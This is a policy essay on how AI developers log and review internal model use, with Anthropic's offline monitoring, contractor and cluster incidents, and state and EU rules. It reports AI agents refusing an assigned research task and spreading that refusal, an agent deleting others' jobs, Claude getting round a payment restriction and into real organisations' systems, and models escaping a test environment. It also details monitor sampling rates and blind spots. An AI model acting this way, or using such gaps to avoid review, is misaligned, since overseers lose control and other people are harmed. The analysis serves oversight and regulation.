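Anthropic's main system for reviewing internal use is offline monitoring, in which AI models read records of what Claude did for staff and flag anything suspicious. Because this happens afterwards, it can't block an action. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on offline monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent. In April, Anthropic wrote that it hoped to improve the coverage of internal monitoring, and on 31 August it announced that it had extended offline monitoring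 to most other ways its staff use agents based on its frontier models.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which falls between those two dates, gives the most detailed figures. Passages quoted by thezvi show that Anthropic logs more than it reviews. For example, it excludes some non-coding use from offline monitoring but keeps logs of most of that use. Anthropic has two monitors. The first receives only the model's output and checks all completions with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools, for most internal users. The second also receives the prompt. It checks a quarter of the potentially consequential actions on the most common coding tools, 0.2 per cent of other API traffic in which the model seems to be using tools, and everything the first monitor flags. According to ai.rud.is, about half of the text that passes through agent tools reaches the second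 monitor at some point.

Researchers read far less, about 50 records a week, after additional software filters out common false alarms and summarises the rest. thezvi reports that this filtering reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also removed most of the true alarms. Anthropic has a reason to accept such losses, because without the filter the same researchers would face about 185 times as many false alarms and would probably miss real problems among them.

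Anthropic gave no percentages when it announced the wider coverage on 31 August, so "most other forms" of agent use could mean that the monitors read everything from those forms or only a small sample from each. In the same announcement, Anthropic admitted that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations (tests that developers run on their models) in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Testers are among the people with the best reasons to use a less-restricted model, so review was limited where many such models were probably in use.

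In August, offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use on clusters with very sensitive resources.

### Whether anyone searches for misuse by staff

Anthropic's monitors have five published targets, which thezvi lists:

- severe violations of what the user wanted, or deceiving the user
- weakening Anthropic's security or AI safety more broadly
- deliberate sabotage of the assigned task
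- attempts to make the model or other agents harder to observe
- anything that contributes to the eight dangerous pathways in the Risk Report, such as a model copying itself out of the company

All five targets describe conduct by a model, though some would also catch a person, such as an employee who told an agent to weaken the company's security. But suppose an employee asks a helpful-only model a series of questions about nerve agents and it answers them all. The model has done what the user wanted, deceived nobody and completed its task, so none of the first four targets covers the conversation. The fifth does not cover it either, because the pathways concern harm that a model causes on its own initiative. The monitor might still flag the conversation, since the monitor is a general-purpose model and would presumably recognise the subject.

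The choice of what to monitor has the same bias. thezvi notes that Anthropic does not monitor steps in which the model uses no tool, on the theory that such steps cannot be dangerous. That is more plausible for a misbehaving model, which has to act to do damage, than for a misbehaving person, who may need only a written answer.

These choices make sense because Anthropic describes the monitoring in an appendix to its chapter on misaligned models, which covers only misalignment that arises by itself. Anthropic argues separately that the risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment is low. thezvi doubts part of that argument, because a person could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause a catastrophe without intending to.

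Anthropic has searched its records for misuse by people at least twice in 2026. In one case, it had an AI model look for harmful biology in stored conversations from its feedback contractors. In another, it checked the logs after contractors obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview. Both searches followed a failure the company already knew about and concerned vendors' workers rather than employees, but they show that Anthropic can search stored conversations for misuse when it has a reason to. A routine search of employees' queries would need much the same software, with a different list of targets and a way to take each person's job into account.

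Ordinary computer security might instead reveal some employee misconduct. ai.rud.is lists ten controls that protect Anthropic's model weights, including two-person approval for access to the weights and central monitoring for unusual activity. These controls could reveal an engineer copying a model, but not necessarily one asking it for dangerous instructions, because that engineer would be using the model in the normal way. The protections do not cover sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic says that no frontier developer currently meets the standard of protecting against them.

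The same list has the best public evidence on attribution at Anthropic. It includes hardware security keys, authorisation of individual devices, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, which tie a login to a person more firmly than a password does. In its August announcement, Anthropic added that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. These measures concern who can reach sensitive systems, and do not show whether a query from a team's script can be traced to the engineer who wrote it.

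AI control researchers, who specialise in preventing harm from models that might be misaligned, review the flagged records. They are a sensible choice for judging whether an agent sabotaged its task, but anyone judging whether a colleague had a good reason for an alarming question needs to know that colleague's work and preferably have some independence from their team.

More recent disclosures follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, all by the model rather than by staff, such as Claude working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic told the affected US government agencies and briefed the White House, so its reviews of internal use can have consequences outside the company. A similar report about staff would be harder to publish, because colleagues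 might recognise the people in it. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so the next one should appear by mid-February 2027.

### OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI also has AI monitors that review what its internal agents have done. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, compares OpenAI's published evidence with Anthropic's. Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are invented records of an agent doing something harmful. OpenAI also reports that its monitor flagged every record that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. It would be even weaker evidence about misuse by staff, since people who misuse a model are unlikely to report their own conversations.

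GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge from the published figures how well either company's offline monitoring works. It recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor for each type of deployment and how long they take to detect an attack. Both figures would be just as useful for assessing how companies monitor for misuse by staff.

As far as GovAI is aware, no company besides Anthropic and OpenAI has published information about offline monitoring of its internal agents. That would mean Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have published nothing on it. The survey does include July 2025 answers for xAI and Zhipu. Meta is in neither edition's table of answers, and Zhipu is the only Chinese developer in either. Any of these companies may still keep complete logs of staff queries for ordinary security reasons, since a company can log queries without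 using AI monitors and can do both without telling the public.

### How to interpret silence

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, advises readers of *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* to assume that a company cannot see all the ways its models are used internally unless it specifically says otherwise. After reviewing public materials, Adler worries that this use is largely unmonitored, even where models write security-critical code or analyse the results of safety tests.

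Adler wants monitoring even at AI companies that fully trust their employees. Adler compares an AI company to a laboratory that studies pathogens, because a model that helps write the security code for the computers it runs on might be able to escape from them. A car maker, by contrast, can drive a faulty prototype around its own campus without endangering anyone outside. Adler therefore treats logging and later analysis as a minimum. As models improve, companies will probably also need systems that can intervene while a model is working.

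Anthropic admits that its monitoring misses some employees and some agent use, which confirms part of this criticism. But "largely unmonitored" is no longer a fair description of its common coding agents, because the company says one of its monitors checks all their completions of a certain type.

Adler's rule is reasonable for monitoring models, since a company with a good system has something to gain from describing it. The rule is less reliable for monitoring staff. A company that explains how it looks for malicious insiders also helps them avoid detection, so it may have good security reasons to say little. Anthropic, for instance, left the specific weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public Risk Report. But a company can still publish the share of staff queries it logs, how long it keeps them, and whether each query can be traced to a named person, without revealing what its software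 searches for.

### What self-reports can establish

A company's account of itself is more credible when it admits a weakness than when it claims a strength. Anthropic has little to gain from inventing the figure of 0.2 per cent, so readers can probably believe it. A company can easily claim to log everything, and outsiders have no second record to check the claim against. Even an honest company can be wrong, as Anthropic showed when it took eleven months to discover the missing safeguards on its contractors' conversations.

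Differences in candour also make comparisons between developers misleading. Anthropic has described its gaps at length, whereas xAI's July answer on safeguards was a single tick. Counting admitted failures would therefore favour xAI, even though it gave readers almost nothing to evaluate.

Outside review can correct for this if the reviewers see more than the company's own account. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Reviewers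 who see only the company's report can't find a cluster that the company forgot to log, though they can find a bad argument in what it wrote. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

Reviewers could check a company's claim about logging without reading the whole log. They could watch employees send twenty queries, chosen at random from all the routes to a model, and later ask the company to find each one and name its sender. If the log missed one query in ten, this test would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one missing query.

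## What incidents reveal about missing records

No developer appears to have published the results of such a test, so the best evidence on how records fail comes from incidents. Anthropic's August Risk Report describes three incidents in which part of the audit trail was missing. In one, there were no flags to prompt the review that should have happened. In another, there was doubt about who had used a login, and in the third, there was no log.

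### Eleven months without flags

Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on the human feedback platforms where contractors had 133 million exchanges. The Next Web traces the failure to a setting intended only for internal use. The setting turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so nothing reached a reviewer.

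Anthropic still had the text of the conversations but had lost the signal that would have shown reviewers where to look. Anyone who checked these platforms for flags would have found none, the same result they would have seen if no contractor had misbehaved.

The lack of flags should have looked suspicious, because some of these contractors were red-teamers whose job was to ask for forbidden things. When Anthropic later searched the same conversations, it flagged an average of more than a hundred a month. The original classifiers would have flagged a different number, but it is very unlikely to have been zero.

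*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the engineering lessons, recommends regularly sending a safety system something it should catch. A weekly check like this on every route would probably have exposed the fault within days. The post also recommends that a setting that turns off blocking never affect logging, since a tester may have a good reason to avoid a block but rarely needs to avoid leaving a record. Banks have made comparable mistakes. JPMorgan, for example, failed to feed some of its trading orders into its surveillance systems.

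The vendors' checks on their workers were not a reliable substitute. Anthropic admits that many vendors' screening could not have kept out even the less skilled attackers its safeguards are meant to stop. It thinks such a person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer.

### What the search of old conversations established

After discovering the fault, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 go through every message that people had sent on the platforms during those eleven months and flag harmful biology. The Next Web's figures for the 1,197 transcripts it flagged as high risk break down as follows:

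| Source of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by Anthropic's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is good evidence that few contractors outside red-teaming openly asked for help with biological weapons. The strength of that evidence depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 would miss, which The Next Web does not report. Anthropic could estimate this by adding invented harmful conversations to the transcripts and counting how many the model flags.

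The evidence about red-teamers is much weaker, even though Anthropic had identified red-teaming as a job an attacker could have got. If ten of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43 per cent of the time. Reading the rest might not have shown whether any were misuse, unless the reviewers also knew which tests each person had been assigned.

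The search is even weaker evidence about employees. Nearly two-thirds of the flagged transcripts came from Anthropic's own teams. Most were probably legitimate tests, and with limited time it made sense to start with transcripts from outside the company. But if nobody read the internal ones, the company was assuming they were innocent because of where they came from, which would have cleared a dishonest employee along with everyone else.

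Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk of an attack, because most of the conversations were short and, as ai.rud.is notes, the company expects serious help with a weapon to take weeks. But one person can have many short conversations, so the argument is stronger if Anthropic could group the transcripts by worker and check that nobody kept returning to the same subject. Neither ai.rud.is nor The Next Web reports whether it did.

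The search was possible only because the company still had the transcripts. With 30-day retention, a company that found the fault in April could have searched less than a tenth of the affected period. Developers have a commercial reason to keep feedback conversations, which are useful for training models, but less reason to keep an engineer's ordinary queries for a year.

Although the search turned up no clear misuse, Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings. Its February Risk Report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In August, the company concluded that the risk its models posed in February had been "low", not "very low" as it had rated it then. ai.rud.is links this correction to known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Raising the rating was reasonable despite the search result, because the safeguards had been weaker than the February report assumed.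 Anthropic also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about.

The August report also raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios attributes that change to recent cybersecurity incidents, not to the missing flags.

### Contractors with a key

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which supply people to annotate and rate text, had obtained an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. According to The Next Web, nobody took model weights or accessed customer data.

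Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outsider, but the contractors had already had access for weeks. Automatic review could have found this without analyzing the content of any prompts. If the company keeps a list of the models that each vendor's workers need, software can raise an alert the first time one of their keys requests a different model.

thezvi reports that Anthropic reviewed the logs afterwards and concluded that the risk was low, so it could evidently see at least some of what the contractors had asked. It is less clear whether it could tell which contractor had asked what. Suppose three contractors share one key, and the log contains a hundred requests for help with programming and two about toxins. The company can suspend the key immediately, but it needs other evidence to find out who asked about toxins, such as device records, the vendor's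 sign-in times, or an honest answer from one of the three.

Anthropic described the culprits as a few contractors, which suggests that it or the vendors identified at least some of them. The public accounts do not explain how they did so, or whether Anthropic could link individual queries to the people who made them.

In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on what may be the same incident. Members of an online forum had reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems, using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The model, the month and the involvement of a vendor all match, but neither Anthropic's statement at the time nor the later accounts establish that this was the same incident. If the group did use one member's login, a log that recorded only the account would have attributed everyone's queries to that member. The member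 could fairly be blamed for letting others use the login, but not automatically for everything they typed.

An unnamed person told reporters that the group had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Stored prompts could confirm or refute this even without the names of those who typed them, but even a complete list of sign-ins would not show what the group used the model for.

Some kinds of misuse can be detected without knowing who sent the queries. In this case, thezvi would worry more about distillation, collecting a model's answers to train another model, than about biological weapons. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as involving roughly 10,000 or more transcripts. That volume would stand out under a single key, whoever was using it.

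### The deleted jobs

In the third incident, an employee gave an open-ended task to an agent that worked on a sensitive cluster without any logging. The agent started other agents, which Anthropic was not monitoring either, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, the programs that researchers run on the cluster. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic found out about these agents through the deletion.

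Anthropic thinks the agent meant to remove only jobs it had started itself and deleted the others by accident, but the company cannot confirm this. The cluster's ordinary records presumably show which account deleted which jobs and when, but not the employee's instructions or the agent's reasoning. Without those, a reviewer could not tell whether the deletion was an error by the agent, an attempt to free up computing power for its own task, or the result of a careless instruction.

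The employee might also have ordered the deletion. Anthropic has given no sign that it suspects this, but without a log the employee can't prove otherwise. In this case, a log would have been at least as useful for clearing an innocent employee as for catching misconduct, which is the use people usually discuss.

The damage was also easy to notice because people's jobs disappeared. If the agent had read a confidential file and sent the employee a summary, no one's work would have stopped, and the logging gap might still be there. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the incident, and its planned central records might close the remaining gaps.

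Another incident in *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* shows how much easier it is to explain what happened when the reasons are recorded. The company had set several agents to search for training data that looks harmless but makes a model misbehave. One agent became uncomfortable with the task, decided to stop looking for new methods, and wrote the decision in a notebook that all the agents shared. Others followed its example. The researchers were mostly watching automatic scores, which stayed normal, and nobody noticed for three days, until someone wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook.

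The record of that experiment was complete from the start and only needed someone to review it. As soon as a person read the notebook, Anthropic could reconstruct what had happened and why. More careful reading would not have helped with the deleted jobs.

### Searching the same records again

A company that keeps its records can search them again if its first search was too narrow. Anthropic had to do this in the summer of 2026, when it was looking for misconduct by models during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the company reviewed its transcripts in response to OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that several OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

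That search covered about 141,000 transcripts. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, then sent Anthropic a letter listing questions that the company had not fully answered, including whether these three incidents were the only ones.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an earlier search for incidents had missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

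The first search failed because it did not include the relevant transcripts, so a better reviewer would not have helped. An outside reviewer exposed the mistake by requesting records, before reading any of them. The wider search also shows that the number of transcripts is no longer a good reason for a company not to search them all, since software can now go through hundreds of millions in weeks.

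Anthropic's search of the contractor conversations could have a similar weakness. It looked for harmful biology, so it might have missed anyone asking for help with hacking or trying to extract the company's secrets. As long as the transcripts exist, Anthropic can search them again for either.

People can also wrongly dismiss problems that a search has found. In its August security announcement, Anthropic reported that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. If the company recorded who dismissed each warning and why, it could check whether certain reviewers or certain kinds of warning accounted for most of the errors.

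### Documented misuse by employees

The contractors with the key are a documented case of staff using a model without permission, though this apparently caused no harm. There seems to be no public case of a frontier developer finding that an employee had used a less-restricted model to prepare an attack, steal secrets or gain power.

The closest case is a dispute at OpenAI over handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after an investigation. OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on handling such information, while the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating an incident for OpenAI. He replied that talking to METR was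 his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

This case shows that a developer will investigate its own researchers and dismiss them for breaking rules, though none of it concerns misuse of a model. It also shows how little outsiders can conclude when a company keeps the evidence to itself. OpenAI gave no further details of the violation, but records of what the three had shared, and with whom, might settle much of the dispute.

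The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that employees do not misuse models. A case becomes public only if the company logs the query, notices the misuse, identifies the person and decides to disclose it. Suppose that someone who misuses a model has a 14 per cent chance of being caught, as in the earlier example about deterrence, and that companies publish one in five of the cases they find. Each case then has about a 3 per cent chance of becoming public. There would be a 75 per cent chance that none of ten cases became public, and a 24 per cent chance that none of fifty did.

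The figure of one in five is a guess, and it may be too high. A company that discovers misuse by an employee can dismiss the person quietly, and it may have to keep the matter private because of privacy law or a police investigation. Publishing would also embarrass the company and might help the next person avoid detection. But a successful attack would be hard to keep secret, so the lack of public reports is better evidence against catastrophic misuse than against minor misuse.

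### Which failures become public

All three main cases come from one company, Anthropic, and one document. This may reflect the company's candour more than the quality of its records. Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

Even Anthropic's list is incomplete. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* gives only a selection of failures and redacts one incident entirely, citing public safety. Before publication, the company had its model Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review described the draft as candid on the whole, but it rated the redacted incident among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models and argued that the company could have published it in a more abstract form.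 Anthropic called the criticism fair and published the report without the incident.

Details can also be left out of the record to protect other organisations. When Anthropic described unintended actions by its models in October, it did not name the organisations whose systems were involved, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

thezvi's reaction to the report depends on how much is missing. If these failures are a large share of all those of similar seriousness, thezvi finds the report mildly reassuring, since some mistakes of this kind were to be expected. If they are a small sample, or if Anthropic has left out the worst, the same cases are bad news. Nobody outside the company can tell which is true, so the three cases cannot be turned into a failure rate. They establish that certain failures happen, even at a company that spends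 heavily on safety.

Selection may also make monitoring look less effective than it is. When a monitor catches a problem within minutes, the company may fix it the same day and never write it up as a safety failure. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* observes that in these cases the systems built to detect problems were almost never the first to do so. An outsider's tip exposed the contractors' key, and the damage the agent caused exposed the gap on the cluster. A fair estimate of how well monitoring works would also need a count of the problems that monitors caught quickly, which Anthropic has not published.

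## What AI laws and proposals require

Anthropic could leave that count out because no law required it to publish one. Three sets of rules deal with the internal use of frontier models: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the European Union's AI Act, which has a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply. None of them clearly obliges a developer to log its staff's queries, trace them to individuals or review them, though they do provide for some reporting to governments.

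| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 (the Act's rules for these models) |
| Log staff queries | No duty | No duty | Logging is one suggested way to monitor a model |
| Trace them to a person | No duty | No duty | Restrictions on sharing accounts |
| Review them | No duty | No duty | Monitoring of devices and networks |
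| Report on internal use | Summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk assessments | Description of how the company has used the model |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly binds large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It requires them to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models" and how it protects unreleased model weights from "internal or external parties". A developer could meet these requirements without logging any queries.

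The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. The office must restrict these summaries to personnel who need to know the information, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. The law does not specify what a summary must contain, so a company could rate the risk from its staff as low without disclosing what share of their queries it logs. Amendments removed risk assessments for internally used models from an earlier version of the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

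The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes some misuse by staff. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, if a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, which would include help to an employee. But a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack that an engineer carried out by directing a helpful-only model step by step would apparently fall outside the definition, however much damage it did.

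Under SB 53, letting outsiders such as vendors' contractors use a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so it does not trigger the public report that a release requires. The law does not define "internal use", so a company could also argue that people on a vendor's platform are not internal users. An earlier version of the bill gave contractors whistleblower protection, but the final law does not.

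A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Based on the public facts, Anthropic probably did not have to report the missing classifier flags, the contractors' key or the deleted jobs.

SB 53 could make a company's promise to log staff queries enforceable. If a company's framework stated that it logs every staff query to a helpful-only model and keeps the logs for a year, California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation. A penalty of that size would be at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. The company could also drop the promise, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Since vague frameworks are harder to violate,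 companies have a reason not to make such a specific promise.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could therefore be liable for claiming to log everything when it knew it did not, but it would have a good defence if it had honestly overlooked a gap, as Anthropic apparently did with its contractors' conversations.

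New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) copies much of California's law, including the definition of catastrophic risk. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. A developer needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

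The office can also add reporting and publication requirements to make developers safer or more transparent. It could probably use this power, without a new statute, to ask what share of staff queries a company logs and how long it keeps the logs. Whether it could make a company start logging is less clear, because the provision mentions reporting and publishing information, not creating records.

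### The European code of practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them a year later, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Developers may follow the code of practice or show compliance another way.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists logging of a model's inputs and outputs as only one of eleven examples of how a developer might monitor a model after putting it on the market. Signatories must take the examples into account but need not adopt any particular one. Their monitoring must include systems that they "provide and/or deploy", which could cover an internal chat tool that runs on a released model. But the purpose is to learn about the model's risks, so statistics without names might be enough.

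The code's security measures deal with insiders more directly. They include background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights, periodic integrity tests of personnel, and software that looks for malicious activity on all networks and devices. But this part of the code is about unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft, and an employee who asks a helpful-only model about nerve agents does none of these if they have permission to use the model.

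The code's closest requirement to attribution is for "restrictions on device and account sharing". An account such as "eval-runner" that eleven people share would be hard to reconcile with this, though the code allows signatories to use alternative measures that achieve the same security objective.

Before releasing a model, signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a report on how they have used it and expect to use it. The report must describe the versions in use and how their safeguards differ. So if staff use a helpful-only version, the AI Office should learn that it exists, though not necessarily who uses it.

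The code's best argument for logging is in its introductory recitals, where signatories recognise that information about a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they discover the incident. They therefore need to keep track of relevant information beforehand. If an incident occurs, they must analyse its causes, including the inputs to the model, and keep what they gather for at least five years. But they need only provide this information "to the best of their knowledge". A company that had deleted the router request after 30 days could report that it no longer knew what the engineer had asked.

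The code bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of independent evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' express permission. This protects the tests, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. But these evaluators may be using a helpful-only model, so a rule requiring developers to log all use of such models would need an exception for the evaluators' records or a separate custodian to hold them.

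### Log-keeping for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act sets explicit logging duties for other AI systems. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the logs must also show who verified the results.

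These duties depend on what a system is for. High-risk purposes include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. A developer that used its own model to rank applicants would have to keep that system's logs. But an engineer who asks a general-purpose model for code is not using a high-risk system merely because the model is powerful or lacks safeguards.

However, the duties may apply to the software that reviews staff queries, because the Act's list of high-risk purposes includes monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour. An AI system that checks employees' queries for misconduct could therefore need its own log, even though the Act does not clearly require the company to log the queries themselves.

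The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk duties, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

### Whether the rules miss internal use

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, identify three gaps that could let internal use escape these rules: their scope is unclear, assessments cannot keep up with models that change continuously, and regulators know too little about what happens inside companies.

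Kwon and Casper's criticism of the scope is partly right. Both state laws require a developer to review its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", and neither defines "extensively". But this threshold applies to only one item in the framework, while they treat it as the trigger for regulation of internal use. A developer must describe how it manages the risks of internal use and send summaries of its assessments even if that use is not extensive.

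The EU AI Act's rules are expected to cover most models that companies use internally for practical work. Recital 97 treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises an exception for a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes code for the company's products would probably not qualify, but a helpful-only model that only a few safety researchers use might, unless it is a version of a model that the company also sells.

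The second gap matters for logging because a company can change its practice between reports. If it turns off logging on one cluster in February and restores it in March, an April summary could accurately describe the current arrangement without mentioning the missing month of records. Kwon and Casper call the states' reporting quarterly, which overstates what SB 53 requires, since the company can choose another reasonable schedule.

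Their third criticism is the most convincing. The two states receive summaries instead of the underlying data, and neither law provides an independent way to verify them. If a company tells California that it can trace every staff query to a person, the state has no routine way to check.

Kwon and Casper consider continuous logging as one solution, with auditable records of changes to models, tests of their capabilities, and incidents. Their list does not include staff queries. Records kept under a law based on that list could show that an engineer had removed a model's safeguards without showing what anyone then asked the model.

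### Confidential reports about insiders

Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a single format for internal-use risk reports that would satisfy all three sets of rules. Whenever a developer started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that this use was safe. The report could generally focus on the developer's most capable or highest-risk internal model.

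The proposal includes indicators of insider threats, intended mainly for confidential submission to regulators. A regulator could then see which routes a company does not log, while that information stays hidden from the company's staff.

For staff queries, useful indicators would include logging coverage, attribution and retention on each access route. The number of investigations would be harder to interpret, because a company that reported none might have honest staff or might never have looked for misuse.

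The proposal is non-binding guidance for developers. A regulator that received such a report would still depend on the company's own account unless it could inspect the records, but it would learn much more than SB 53 requires the summaries to contain.

### Bills in Congress

Three bills in the US Congress would each set up a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None had become law by 4 December 2026. These shared provisions address the dangers of models and do not by themselves require a company to keep records of its staff's queries.

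The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would do the most to let outsiders see internal use, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators could use test queries to check a company's logs. But being on site would not automatically give them the right to search staff logs, and they could not examine queries the company never logged. The final law would need to address both points if Congress wanted evaluators to check on staff as well as models.

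Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. By then, the company will have used the model internally for weeks or months, and a model it never releases, such as Anthropic's Model 2, might not need approval. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, has a similar limitation. Kwon and Casper explain that it would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but would ban non-compliant deployment only when a model left the developer's custody.

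Congress could also weaken the existing rules. A draft from June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

The White House may get results sooner, because its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors could test a company's logs if their assignment included the company's internal use of its models.

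### Should the law require logs?

One reason for a legal duty is that developers would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster. If an employee used a helpful-only model to make a biological weapon, most victims would have no connection to the company. Competition makes the problem worse. Kwon and Casper argue that companies have strong incentives to deploy internal models quickly and accept greater security risks, because protective measures cost money and slow them down.

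A law could also bind a company's leaders, who can otherwise decide whether anyone logs their own queries. It would make existing law easier to enforce too, because a ban on misleading safety statements is of limited use without records that would contradict them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues more generally that transparency is insufficient. SB 53 mostly holds developers to commitments they wrote themselves, which does little if a company never commits to logging.

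One argument for leaving logging to developers is that they know their own systems better than lawmakers do. A law that required logs of "chat sessions" could soon be out of date if staff did most of their work through agents, and companies might focus on complying with it instead of monitoring the riskiest access routes. Kwon and Casper also warn that rules covering too much internal activity could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. A complete log would be a valuable target for thieves. It would also contain a lot of information about employees, so a new logging duty would have to respect their rights under data protection and employment law.

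Opponents can add that no employee of a frontier developer is publicly known to have used a less-restricted model to cause serious harm, though the lack of public cases is weak evidence. Companies already have reasons to monitor their staff, such as protecting trade secrets, but these give them more reason to look for theft than for questions about weapons.

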